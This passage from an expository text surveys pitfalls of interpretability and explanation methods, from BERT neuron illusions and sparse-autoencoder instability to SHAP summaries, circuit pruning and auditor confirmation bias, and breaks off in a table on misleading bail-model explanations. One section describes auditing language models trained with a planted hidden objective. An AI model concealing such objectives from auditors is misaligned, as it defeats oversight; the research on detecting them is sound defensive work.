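The classic warning about reading top examples comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each neuron they examined, they read the ten sentences from a corpus that activated it most.

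On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect song titles. The sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs such as "Mad World". On one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences described events with exact dates, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who searched only one corpus would have found a clear pattern, but a different one depending on the corpus.

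Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how common such patterns were. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been selected using a neuron, using a random direction in the activations, or by chance.

| What selected the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
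| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The low figure for chance suggests that the annotators weren't just inventing patterns. But random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern isn't evidence that a neuron is a special unit in the model. With so few sets, neurons could still have a modest advantage. The patterns also depended on the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

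Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why the same direction can seem to mean different things in different corpora. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the top sentences from each come from different places. Second, BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Norway are mostly fishing ports and those in India are in the mountains, but "north" doesn't mean fishing or mountains. The third reason is human error. Some annotators found almost three times as many patterns per direction as others.

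Some directions kept the same meaning in all four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each common word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs. It happened in all four for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

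This experiment covered one layer of an old model, and researchers designed SAE latents to be more specific than neurons. But people still label latents by reading the examples from a corpus that activate them most, so the advice applies to latents too.

### The data an SAE learns from

In a 2024 case study, researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chatbot. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on general web text and the other on real conversations with chatbots. The researchers then used latents from each SAE to approximate the model's "refusal direction", a concept vector calculated as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

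The most relevant latents in the chat SAE were active at the end of harmful requests. One of the top three in the web-text SAE was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. This is probably because ordinary web text contains few requests for harmful help, so an SAE with a limited dictionary gains little from using a latent for them. An auditor with only the web-text SAE could have concluded that the model had no clear internal feature for refusal. The study used one small model, and it trained only one SAE on each dataset, so the random seed may explain some of the difference.

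The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns, and SAEs with largely different latents can still have similar scores. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if it closely matched a latent in the reference, both in the direction it adds to the reconstruction and in the weights that determine when it is active. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the shared fraction was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, and their individual latents detected known concepts about as well.

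Looser matches could have quite different labels. In one pair, the small SAE's latent had a label about medical topics, particularly cancer, while its counterpart in the reference had one about mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting activations that were far apart instead of sampling at random. This gave higher label scores in 79% of comparisons, but generally worse reconstructions. A developer who judged SAEs by their label scores could choose the one that represents the model less accurately.

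### Dictionary size and random seed

A small dictionary tends to merge related features into one latent, and a large one tends to split a feature into several. The finer distinctions in a large dictionary may not exist in the model. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with two true features, in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two latents. In a benchmark of over 200 SAEs, increasing the size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and label scores for every design but worsened absorption for all but one. An auditor therefore can't judge how much of a model's processing concerns a topic by counting the latents whose labels mention it.

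Even the seed, which only sets the random starting values, affects which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. With 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of latents were shared across seeds. SAEs trained with the penalty on latent values were more stable than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and shouldn't count as a complete list of the features the model uses.

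Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent in one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others on average. Roughly half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. The average is much higher than 30%, but the dictionaries were an eighth of the size, the model was much smaller and the matching rule was less strict.

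According to Gerasimov and colleagues, some latents are unstable because SAEs trained with different seeds can describe the same region of activation space with different axes. Similarly, a map works equally well with north-south and east-west axes or with both axes turned by 30 degrees. If the activations in a plane don't favor particular axes, each SAE may learn a different pair, so the latents will differ even though the plane is the same. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

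In GPT-2, the region covered by one seed's unstable latents also fit those from other seeds well. But its effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's, so finding the region again is much weaker evidence of shared structure than finding the same latent again. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that all instability arises in this way.

They also found that removing stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable latents more often described punctuation or fragments of words. The instability is therefore less of a concern for someone who wants a general picture of the model, but it may still matter to an auditor looking for a rare behaviour that hardly affects an average over ordinary text.

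More training doesn't solve the problem, since the unstable share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. A better remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries this way. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

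Stability alone doesn't show that a latent corresponds to something the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues first tested whether SAEs could recover known directions from artificial activations. They made the activations from 3,200 directions, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

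Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers used a null comparison, an analysis run where there should be little or nothing to find. They trained three versions of an SAE, each with one part kept at or near its random starting values and everything else trained as usual. In the first, each latent kept a random direction throughout training. In the second, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the weights that determine when a latent is active stayed random.

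| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that high scores on the standard tests are poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. When an SAE has tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

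However, the last column combines results from different SAEs. The version with fixed random directions did best at detecting concepts but scored only about 0.56 on changing facts, where the version with movable directions did best. The limit on movement is also looser than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is a very strong alignment in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

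The label scores also need careful interpretation. A label describes when a latent is active, and training could still adjust this in the two versions with random or nearly random directions. When the weights that determine activity stayed random, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

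Harder tests can distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and editing a few latents controlled this behaviour much less well when the SAE's directions were random. In another experiment, researchers used SAEs to work out the positions of chess pieces from the activations of a model trained on chess moves. The SAEs scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on an untrained model. But simple probes scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed some of the information in the activations.

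### Known concepts and unknown ones

The chess result fits a distinction made by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position* between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. They accept that SAEs often do badly on known concepts. For example, across 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the activations directly. This makes sense, because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations.

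Unlike probes, SAEs can suggest concepts that nobody has thought of. Peng and colleagues give the example of researchers who want to know what makes people click on news headlines. An SAE gives them a long list of candidate concepts, from which they pick out the latents that predict clicks and label them. They can then mark the headlines for each concept directly and test whether it predicts clicks. This test doesn't use the latent, so it matters little if the latent missed some of the relevant headlines.

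This is a good argument for using an SAE to generate hypotheses, and it applies to audits too. An auditor who finds a latent that seems to represent a customer's nationality can vary the nationality in the prompt and see whether the model's answers change. This test can expose a false lead but can't reveal a concept missing from the list, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a dictionary learns much less than one who finds something and confirms it.

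### A dictionary shared across models

One way to look for what a dictionary misses is to compare the model with others, which assumes that different models represent similar things. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives some support for this assumption. SAEs from trained models were much more similar to each other than to SAEs from models with random weights, so the similarities can't come only from the statistics of the text.

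Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary on the activations of four language models at once and label its latents once. To audit a fifth model, they run all five on the same text and fit a linear map $D$ that predicts the new model's activations $h$ from the shared latents $z_A$. The remainder is

$$r = h - D z_A$$

and they train a second, smaller SAE on $r$ alone. The shared latents let the auditor compare the new model with familiar ones, and the second SAE covers what the shared dictionary failed to capture.

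Researchers tested this by giving models a hidden objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then ranked latents by how much more active they were when the model pursued the objective than when it gave ordinary answers. The second SAE ranked a latent for the planted objective first in all six runs across two models. The researchers compared methods on only one model. There, the best such latent ranked 12th in an SAE trained on that model alone and 9th in a dictionary trained on a pair of models, below features common to all chatbots.

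The test was easier than a real audit, because the ranking relied on prompts that already brought out the hidden objective. An auditor who didn't know which prompts to use might never have seen the latent. The remainder must also contain many ordinary features along with the new model's peculiarities. The shared dictionary left 59% of the variation in the activations unexplained for Mistral, one of the audited models, and 32–53% even for the models it was trained on.

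The choice of reference models affects the result much as the choice of baseline does, because anything the reference models all share counts as normal, including faults. When Wu and Che audited Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, against four Western-trained ones, the remainder contained a group of latents about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law and order. They point out that these latents might not stand out against reference models with backgrounds more like Qwen's.

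### Selecting by activation, causal effect or label

Even with a good dictionary, an auditor can examine only a few latents closely. The easiest rule is to choose the latents that are most active on the inputs of interest, or whose activity differs most between two groups of inputs. But highly active latents aren't always important. Shi and colleagues describe a layer in which the direction with the most variation had almost no effect on the model's output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

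A part of a model's representation that holds little of the variance can still strongly affect the model's output. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues review, researchers split a model's representation of a concept into a small part, chosen for its influence on the words the model would produce, and a large remainder. The small part held only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced it with the matching part of another concept's representation, that other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder instead.

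Selecting by causal effect means changing each latent and measuring how the output changes. This can find latents that an auditor would otherwise ignore, such as the latent for the word "short" in the spelling example, which seems irrelevant to how the model knows a word's first letter. Setting it to zero lowered the score for the correct letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent changed that score by more than 0.5.

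The result of a causal test still depends on which output the auditor measures and how large a change they make. A latent that doesn't affect spelling may affect something else, and a large change can damage the model's answers in general. Wu and Che stopped their models from promoting the planted objectives by suppressing a few directions, and this didn't change the rate of promotion in unrelated answers, but they note that it could also make the answers generic. Testing every latent is slow, so it makes sense to shortlist latents by activity and then choose among them by causal effect.

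An appealing label is the weakest reason to select a latent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could get high label scores, even though few of their latents reappeared across seeds. But they also found that labels contain some information, since GPT-5 could tell stable latents from unstable ones with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

Searching by label can also return latents whose labels match only by chance. If one latent in 10,000 received a label about deception by accident, a dictionary of 73,728 latents would contain about seven, and an auditor who searched for "deception" would find them all. Wu and Che treat every label as a hypothesis to check with new examples, altered prompts and causal tests. An auditor can reduce the risk further by setting the selection rule before reading any labels, and by using more than one corpus to label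 the chosen latents.

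## Choosing how much of the result to show

After an auditor has chosen the features, the baseline and the latents to examine, the result is usually still too long to present in full. A loan model may have 200 columns, each with a score, and a language model has thousands of internal connections that affect every answer a little. Someone has to shorten the result, and how they do it can change what a reader concludes, even if every number in the full version is correct.

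### Top-k lists

The most common short form is a top-k list, which shows the *k* features with the largest scores. Suppose the full explanation of one loan decision looks like this:

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 |
| Employment | 0.20 |
| Debt | 0.10 |
| Five columns derived from the postcode | 0.08 each |

The five postcode columns add up to 0.40, more than income, but a list of the top three features would show only income, employment and debt. A reader would think that the applicant's address played no part. A top-four list would be little better, because it would add one postcode column at 0.08 and make the address look like the least important factor. Only the full list of eight features shows all of the postcode's credit.

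If the analyst adds up the postcode columns before cutting the list, postcode comes first. Splitting a column can change its total credit, so the sum may differ from the score that postcode would get as a single feature. It is still a much better estimate than the zero a reader might infer from the top-three list.

Another option is to keep however many features it takes to cover, say, 90% of the total. Because feature scores can be negative, the analyst must also choose which total to use. Suppose 100 features each raise the model's output by 0.1 and 90 others each lower it by 0.1. The net effect is 1.0, and nine of the features that raise the output cover 90% of it. If the analyst ignores the signs, the total is 19, and covering 90% of that takes 171 features.

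Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found the same effect on a large scale in language models. A single predicted token depended on 3,000 to 200,000 components when measured against the total ignoring signs, but on dozens when measured against the net effect. In the main model, which uses the GPT-2 small design, 53 components covered 90% of the net effect.

A small count against the net could be an artefact, as it partly is in the example with 190 features. Oskin therefore kept only eight components at the position where the model makes its prediction and set the others to zero. The model still produced the same token, which never happened with eight random components in 115 predictions. This is good evidence that a few components can be enough to produce the answer at that position, although the model had already processed the earlier text in full.

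### Averages over many people

To describe a model as a whole, analysts usually average the absolute values of each feature's scores over everyone in the data and rank the features by the result. The SHAP software offers this ranking as standard. All ten developers whom Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed for *Summarize with Caution* used such rankings somewhere in their work.

An average doesn't show how a feature's effect is spread across people. A feature that changes everyone's score by 0.1 has the same average effect as one that changes the scores of a tenth of people by 1.0 and leaves the rest unchanged. A feature that takes 2.0 off the scores of 1% of applicants has an average effect of only 0.02, so it could easily miss the list of top features, even though an auditor might care about it more than any feature listed.

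Okeson and colleagues compared several summaries of a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000. Capital gain ranked third by average score, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but were among the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by average but second by range (the gap between a feature's highest and lowest scores) because a few people had extreme losses.

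Seven of the developers then looked at the usual ranking for a model, and after that at four different rankings side by side. They became less sure of what the model had learned, and some of them used the disagreements to find outliers and likely data errors. They also worried that comparing rankings would take too long. The study suggests that seeing only one ranking had made these developers overconfident. It can't show that four rankings lead to better decisions, because it had only seven participants and they all saw the rankings in the same order.

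### Minimal sufficient subsets

Instead of ranking features, an explanation can name a few that are enough to produce the prediction. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of features that alone keeps the prediction and has no feature to spare. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, define it as a set $S$ for which

$$m(S) = m(x) \quad \text{and} \quad m(S') \neq m(x) \ \text{ for every smaller } S' \text{ inside } S$$

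where $m(x)$ is the prediction on the full input and $m(S)$ is the prediction with only the features in $S$ present. Such a set is as small as it can be made by removing features, but a different sufficient set might be smaller still.

For example, a bank might approve anyone who has a good income and also has a good job record, good savings or both.

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient subsets |
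|---|---|---|
| All three good | Approved | Income and job record; income and savings |
| All three bad | Refused | Income; job record and savings |
| Only savings good | Refused | Income |

A letter telling the second applicant that she was refused because of low income would be correct, since low income is enough for a refusal. But if she raised only her income and applied again, the bank would refuse her because of her job record and savings. To get the loan, she has to change at least one feature in every sufficient subset, which means improving her income and at least one of the other two.

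The third applicant shows how subsets and Shapley values can disagree. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) study this rule in abstract form in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, using all eight combinations of good and bad values, equally weighted, as the baseline. The bank approves three of the eight, so the scores must add up to the drop from an average of 0.375 to 0. Income gets −0.417, job record −0.042 and savings +0.083. Low income alone guarantees rejection, yet job record and savings also get scores, and the score for savings is the second-largest in absolute size.

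A feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient subset can even get the largest Shapley value. Another of Huang and Marques-Silva's rules outputs 1 if the fourth feature is on and exactly two of the first three are on. When all four are on, the output is 0, and the first three features alone guarantee it. But the fourth gets a Shapley value of about +0.17, while the other three get about −0.12 each. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that problems of this kind can arise with any number of features above two or three, and conclude that Shapley values are the wrong foundation for explanations.

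Defenders of Shapley values can reply that savings get a positive score because good savings make approval more likely on average. The proof also shows only that such rules exist, not how often trained models behave like them.

Subsets also have a serious weakness, because they leave out effects that cancel. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that rates a beer review by adding up scores for appearance, smell and taste. In the review, the appearance is "amazing" (+1), the smell is "good" (+0.6) and the taste is "bad" (−0.6), so the total is 1. The words about appearance are enough to produce that total, so the minimal sufficient subset leaves out smell and taste. The Shapley values include both, with 0.40 for "good" and −0.23 for "bad".

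Subsets also depend on how the software removes the other features. Camburu and colleagues delete them or replace them with a baseline. Huang and Marques-Silva require the prediction to stay the same whatever values the other features take. This guarantee is much stronger, but it covers combinations that no real applicant has, and meeting it for a complicated model may take so many features that the explanation is no longer short.

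Camburu and colleagues suggest showing both kinds of explanation, which seems right for an audit. A refused customer probably learns more from the subsets, if the bank lists all of them.

### Pruning a circuit

Circuits have to leave out much more. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,500 connections between its components, and a typical published circuit keeps a few per cent of them. ACDC, a widely used program, tests the connections one at a time. It replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from an altered prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold.

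A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely, and no threshold is the natural choice. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried eleven thresholds for each model and chose one by weighing circuit size against accuracy. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two or three.

The replacement signal matters as well. Replacing a signal to remove its effect is called ablation, and there are several ways to do it:

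| Replacement | Information removed |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything the connection carries |
| The average over similar prompts | Only what varies between those prompts |
| The signal from one altered prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how the choice of replacement signal changes the result, using a tiny network built to run a known program. One of its connections matters only because it carries the position of each character. Position is the same in every prompt, so the connection appears unnecessary when its signal is replaced with the signal from another prompt, but essential when the signal is replaced with zeros, which remove the position. An earlier study gave three circuit-finding programs imperfect scores on this network because it compared circuits found with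 one kind of replacement to an answer key based on the other. All three programs got a perfect score when the answer key was based on the same replacement as the circuits.

Miller and colleagues also retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2. In a sentence where John and Mary go to a shop and John buys flowers for someone, the circuit is supposed to make the model predict "Mary". The original researchers reported that the circuit alone recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Other reasonable ways of running the test gave results above 100% or below 0%. A negative result means the circuit prefers the wrong name.

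The choice should depend on the question, as it does with baselines. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if the circuit should include the decision to predict a name at all, and averages if it should include only which name to predict.

### One model, many circuits

Even with a fixed ablation method, the search can produce different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that circuits changed substantially when they resampled the prompts, reworded them or altered the program's settings. They recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap. Some of this instability is ordinary estimation error. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a more principled way to score connections, which produced circuits at least as stable under resampling as those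 from a standard method.

Better estimates won't help if the model contains several good circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that handles the John-and-Mary task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each produced the right name every time.

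This is strong evidence that a small, accurate circuit need not be unique, but weaker evidence that the two circuits work independently. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including 93% of the second circuit's connections, accuracy was 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. So either the second circuit needs some of the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the connections outside both circuits interfere with it.

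Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, deals with one source of variation, the pruning threshold. The method starts from an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the internal features behind one answer affect each other. It prunes this graph under many settings and gives each connection $e$ a stability score

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings under which } e \text{ survives}}{\text{total number of settings}}$$

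Connections that always survive form the core. Parekh calls the others "contingent" if they survive at least half the time and "noise" if they don't. In two small language models, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of connections that survived at least once. With nine settings, the core still held 81% of the total strength of the connections in one model and 89% in the other.

If the settings are nested, so that each keeps everything a stricter one keeps, the core is the same as the result of the strictest setting, and the other runs add nothing. Parekh avoids this by pairing strict limits on features with loose limits on connections, and the reverse. However, the paper's detailed breakdown, in which 625 connections (2.5% of the total) always survive, uses three nested settings, so that core is just the result of the strictest one.

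"Noise" also seems too strong a word for connections with low stability scores. Every setting prunes by strength, so a weak connection will usually get a low score even if it affects the answer. In one check, stability had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the estimated effect of removing a connection. The scores help identify connections that depend on the threshold, but they don't cover changes in the prompt, the ablation method or the internal features. The tests used short factual prompts, such as questions about capital cities.

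Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They used common words for some circuits and rarer words for others. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for the same kind of word shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for two circuits for different kinds.

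The researchers tested whether the small difference means that the model has a separate mechanism for rare words. They took the connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind of word and added them to the connections that all the circuits shared. The additions helped with other kinds of words 81–97% as much as with the kind they came from. The researchers conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism. As a check, they trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and there the connections added from one rule's circuits did not help with the other rule. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

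Their results also raise a doubt about keeping only the connections that always survive. In the largest model, connections found for every kind of word recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of it. If a model has several interchangeable routes, a strict rule can throw out every one of them, because each is missing from some circuit. CIRCUS varies thresholds instead of words, so it may not have this problem. Still, an analyst should check how well the core performs alone before presenting it as the circuit.

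That check can also mislead, because many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including ones that the program deleted. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' models, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### How much a reader can take in

Longer explanations leave out less, but people use them less well. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran an experiment with 125 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs with a list of concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp", and marked which ones were present. They then used weighted lists of those concepts to guess which of four scenes a classifier had predicted. One group saw example images instead of concepts.

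| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

When people were shown 32 concepts instead of 8, they missed more of what was in the picture and took more than twice as long, and their guesses were no better. Even the best result was barely better than the result with example images.

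Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, while existing methods use hundreds. The evidence for that limit is mostly about preference. After seeing how accurate explanations with 4 to 64 concepts were, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. Marking every concept in a photograph is harder than reading a finished list of reasons, so the recognition figures probably overstate the difficulty for someone reading a letter from a bank.

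### What to print beside a short explanation

A short explanation can include a note of what it leaves out. In the postcode example, the bank could group the related columns and then write: "Postcode 0.40, income 0.30, employment 0.20. These make up 0.90 of a total of 1.00. One smaller factor, debt, is not shown." This is hardly longer than the original top-three list, and it puts the largest factor first.

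Other short forms need different notes:

| Short form | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Top-k list | The share of the total shown, with positive and negative scores counted separately; the largest group of related features left out |
| Global average | How many people the feature matters for, and its largest effect on anyone |
| Minimal sufficient subset | How the software treated the other features; whether other subsets exist, or whether nobody looked |
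| Circuit | The threshold and ablation method; the accuracy of the selected connections alone; how many of them reappear in repeated searches |

The positive and negative totals matter most when effects cancel. If some omitted features add 0.50 and others subtract 0.50, a note that they contribute "0.00 in total" is correct, but a reader would probably think that none of them had any effect.

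## How auditors come to pick explanations that confirm their beliefs

Auditors often see several explanations of the same model before they write their reports, because many of the choices involved have more than one defensible answer. Suppose an auditor suspects that a loan model relies on applicants' postcodes. She runs SHAP, which ranks postcode ninth in importance. That looks wrong to her, so she searches for a fault and finds that the model receives the postcode as five columns, which the software scored separately. She groups the columns, postcode moves up to second, and she writes up that result.

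Grouping the columns was a good decision. But if postcode had come second on the first run, the auditor wouldn't have looked for a fault, and she would have missed any that made postcode look too important, such as an unusual background sample. She therefore corrects errors that hide the answer she expects but not those that produce it. Someone could do this on purpose, but an honest auditor will do it too if she rechecks only the results that look wrong.

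### How much a chosen result is worth

Suppose an explanation has a 60% chance of ranking postcode near the top if postcode matters to the model, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If an auditor chooses one explanation in advance and it ranks postcode near the top, that result is three times as likely if postcode matters as if it doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3). An auditor who was 50% confident beforehand that postcode matters should now be 75% confident.

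Now suppose she has six versions of the explanation to try, each independent of the others, and reports a success if any of them shows postcode near the top. The likelihood ratio falls to

$$\frac{1-(1-0.6)^6}{1-(1-0.2)^6} = \frac{0.996}{0.738} \approx 1.35$$

| Versions available | Finds postcode if it matters | Finds postcode if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
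| 1 | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% | 2.33 | 70% |
| 3 | 94% | 49% | 1.92 | 66% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 74% | 1.35 | 57% |

With six versions of the explanation to try, an auditor who expects postcode to matter would find one that includes it for 74% of models that ignore postcode. A colleague who expects postcode not to matter, and who stops at the first explanation without it, would find one 95% of the time even if postcode does matter. Both could work carefully on the same model and become more confident in opposite conclusions.

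The auditor can restore most of the lost information by reporting how many versions failed first. Each failure is twice as probable if postcode doesn't matter (0.8 against 0.4), so it halves the likelihood ratio. A success on the second try has a ratio of 1.5, and one on the third has a ratio of 0.75, which is slight evidence that postcode doesn't matter.

Real tries are correlated because they use the same model and usually much of the same data. If all six versions always gave the same result, the extra five would leave the ratio at 3. If they all agreed in this way half the time and were independent the other half, the ratio would be about 1.7.

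But results from different versions may be more strongly correlated when the feature matters. A real effect might appear in every version, or in none if the method can't detect it, while false alarms vary from one version to the next. If the six results always agree when postcode matters and are independent when it doesn't, the chance of at least one success is still 0.6 in the first case but 0.738 in the second. The ratio is 0.81, so a success somewhere among the six is slight evidence against the auditor's belief.

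Agreement among tries is also weaker evidence when the tries are correlated. Six successes in six tries would have a likelihood ratio of 729 if the tries were independent, but only about 3.2 if they were fully correlated half the time.

### Choosing between conflicting explanations

Practitioners often have several explanations to choose from. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

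In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for a neural network that sorts criminal defendants into high and low risk. When a pair disagreed, they said which explanation they would rely on and why. In 32% of cases, they chose one because it fitted their intuition better. One participant, for example, thought it unlikely that every feature had counted towards the same outcome. In another 33%, they cited the method's theory or publication date, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

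Choosing an explanation because it matches intuition is the most worrying of these reasons. Someone can decide that SHAP suits tabular data before seeing any results, and this preference won't favour the answer they expect. But they have to see an explanation's answer to judge whether it fits their intuition, so choosing between two explanations this way resembles the two-version case in the table. The study was small and relied on participants' own accounts of their reasons. Some may have chosen by intuition and then cited the theory, in which case 32% is too low.

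Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they handled disagreements between explanations in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way of resolving them. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

Researchers who study explanations can also favor those that confirm their beliefs. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), Pafla, Larson and Hancock describe reviewing machine-made highlights of a text before their experiment. They liked highlights that matched the words they would have picked themselves, and felt disappointed and frustrated when the highlights didn't match. They call this "explanation confirmation bias" and suspect that participants did the same, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

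In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) measured how much more often people agree with a prediction when its explanation fits their prior beliefs. Participants guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 from the person's age and education, using a prediction and an explanation that named the more important feature. The researchers invented both, so they could change the explanation without changing the prediction. Seventy participants already believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with the prediction 90.7% of the time when the explanation named education and 83.6% when it named age.

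This effect is modest, but the explanations must have caused it, because the predictions were the same. The predictions already fitted the participants' beliefs, which left little room for agreement to rise, so the effect might otherwise have been larger. The study measured agreement with a prediction, and an auditor choosing which explanation to report might behave differently.

### Trusting a model for the expected reasons

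An explanation that names acceptable reasons can make a bad model look trustworthy. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to help judges decide on bail. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse.

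In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Shown | Absent | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Shown | Shown | 10% |
| Second explanation | Absent | Absent | 70% |
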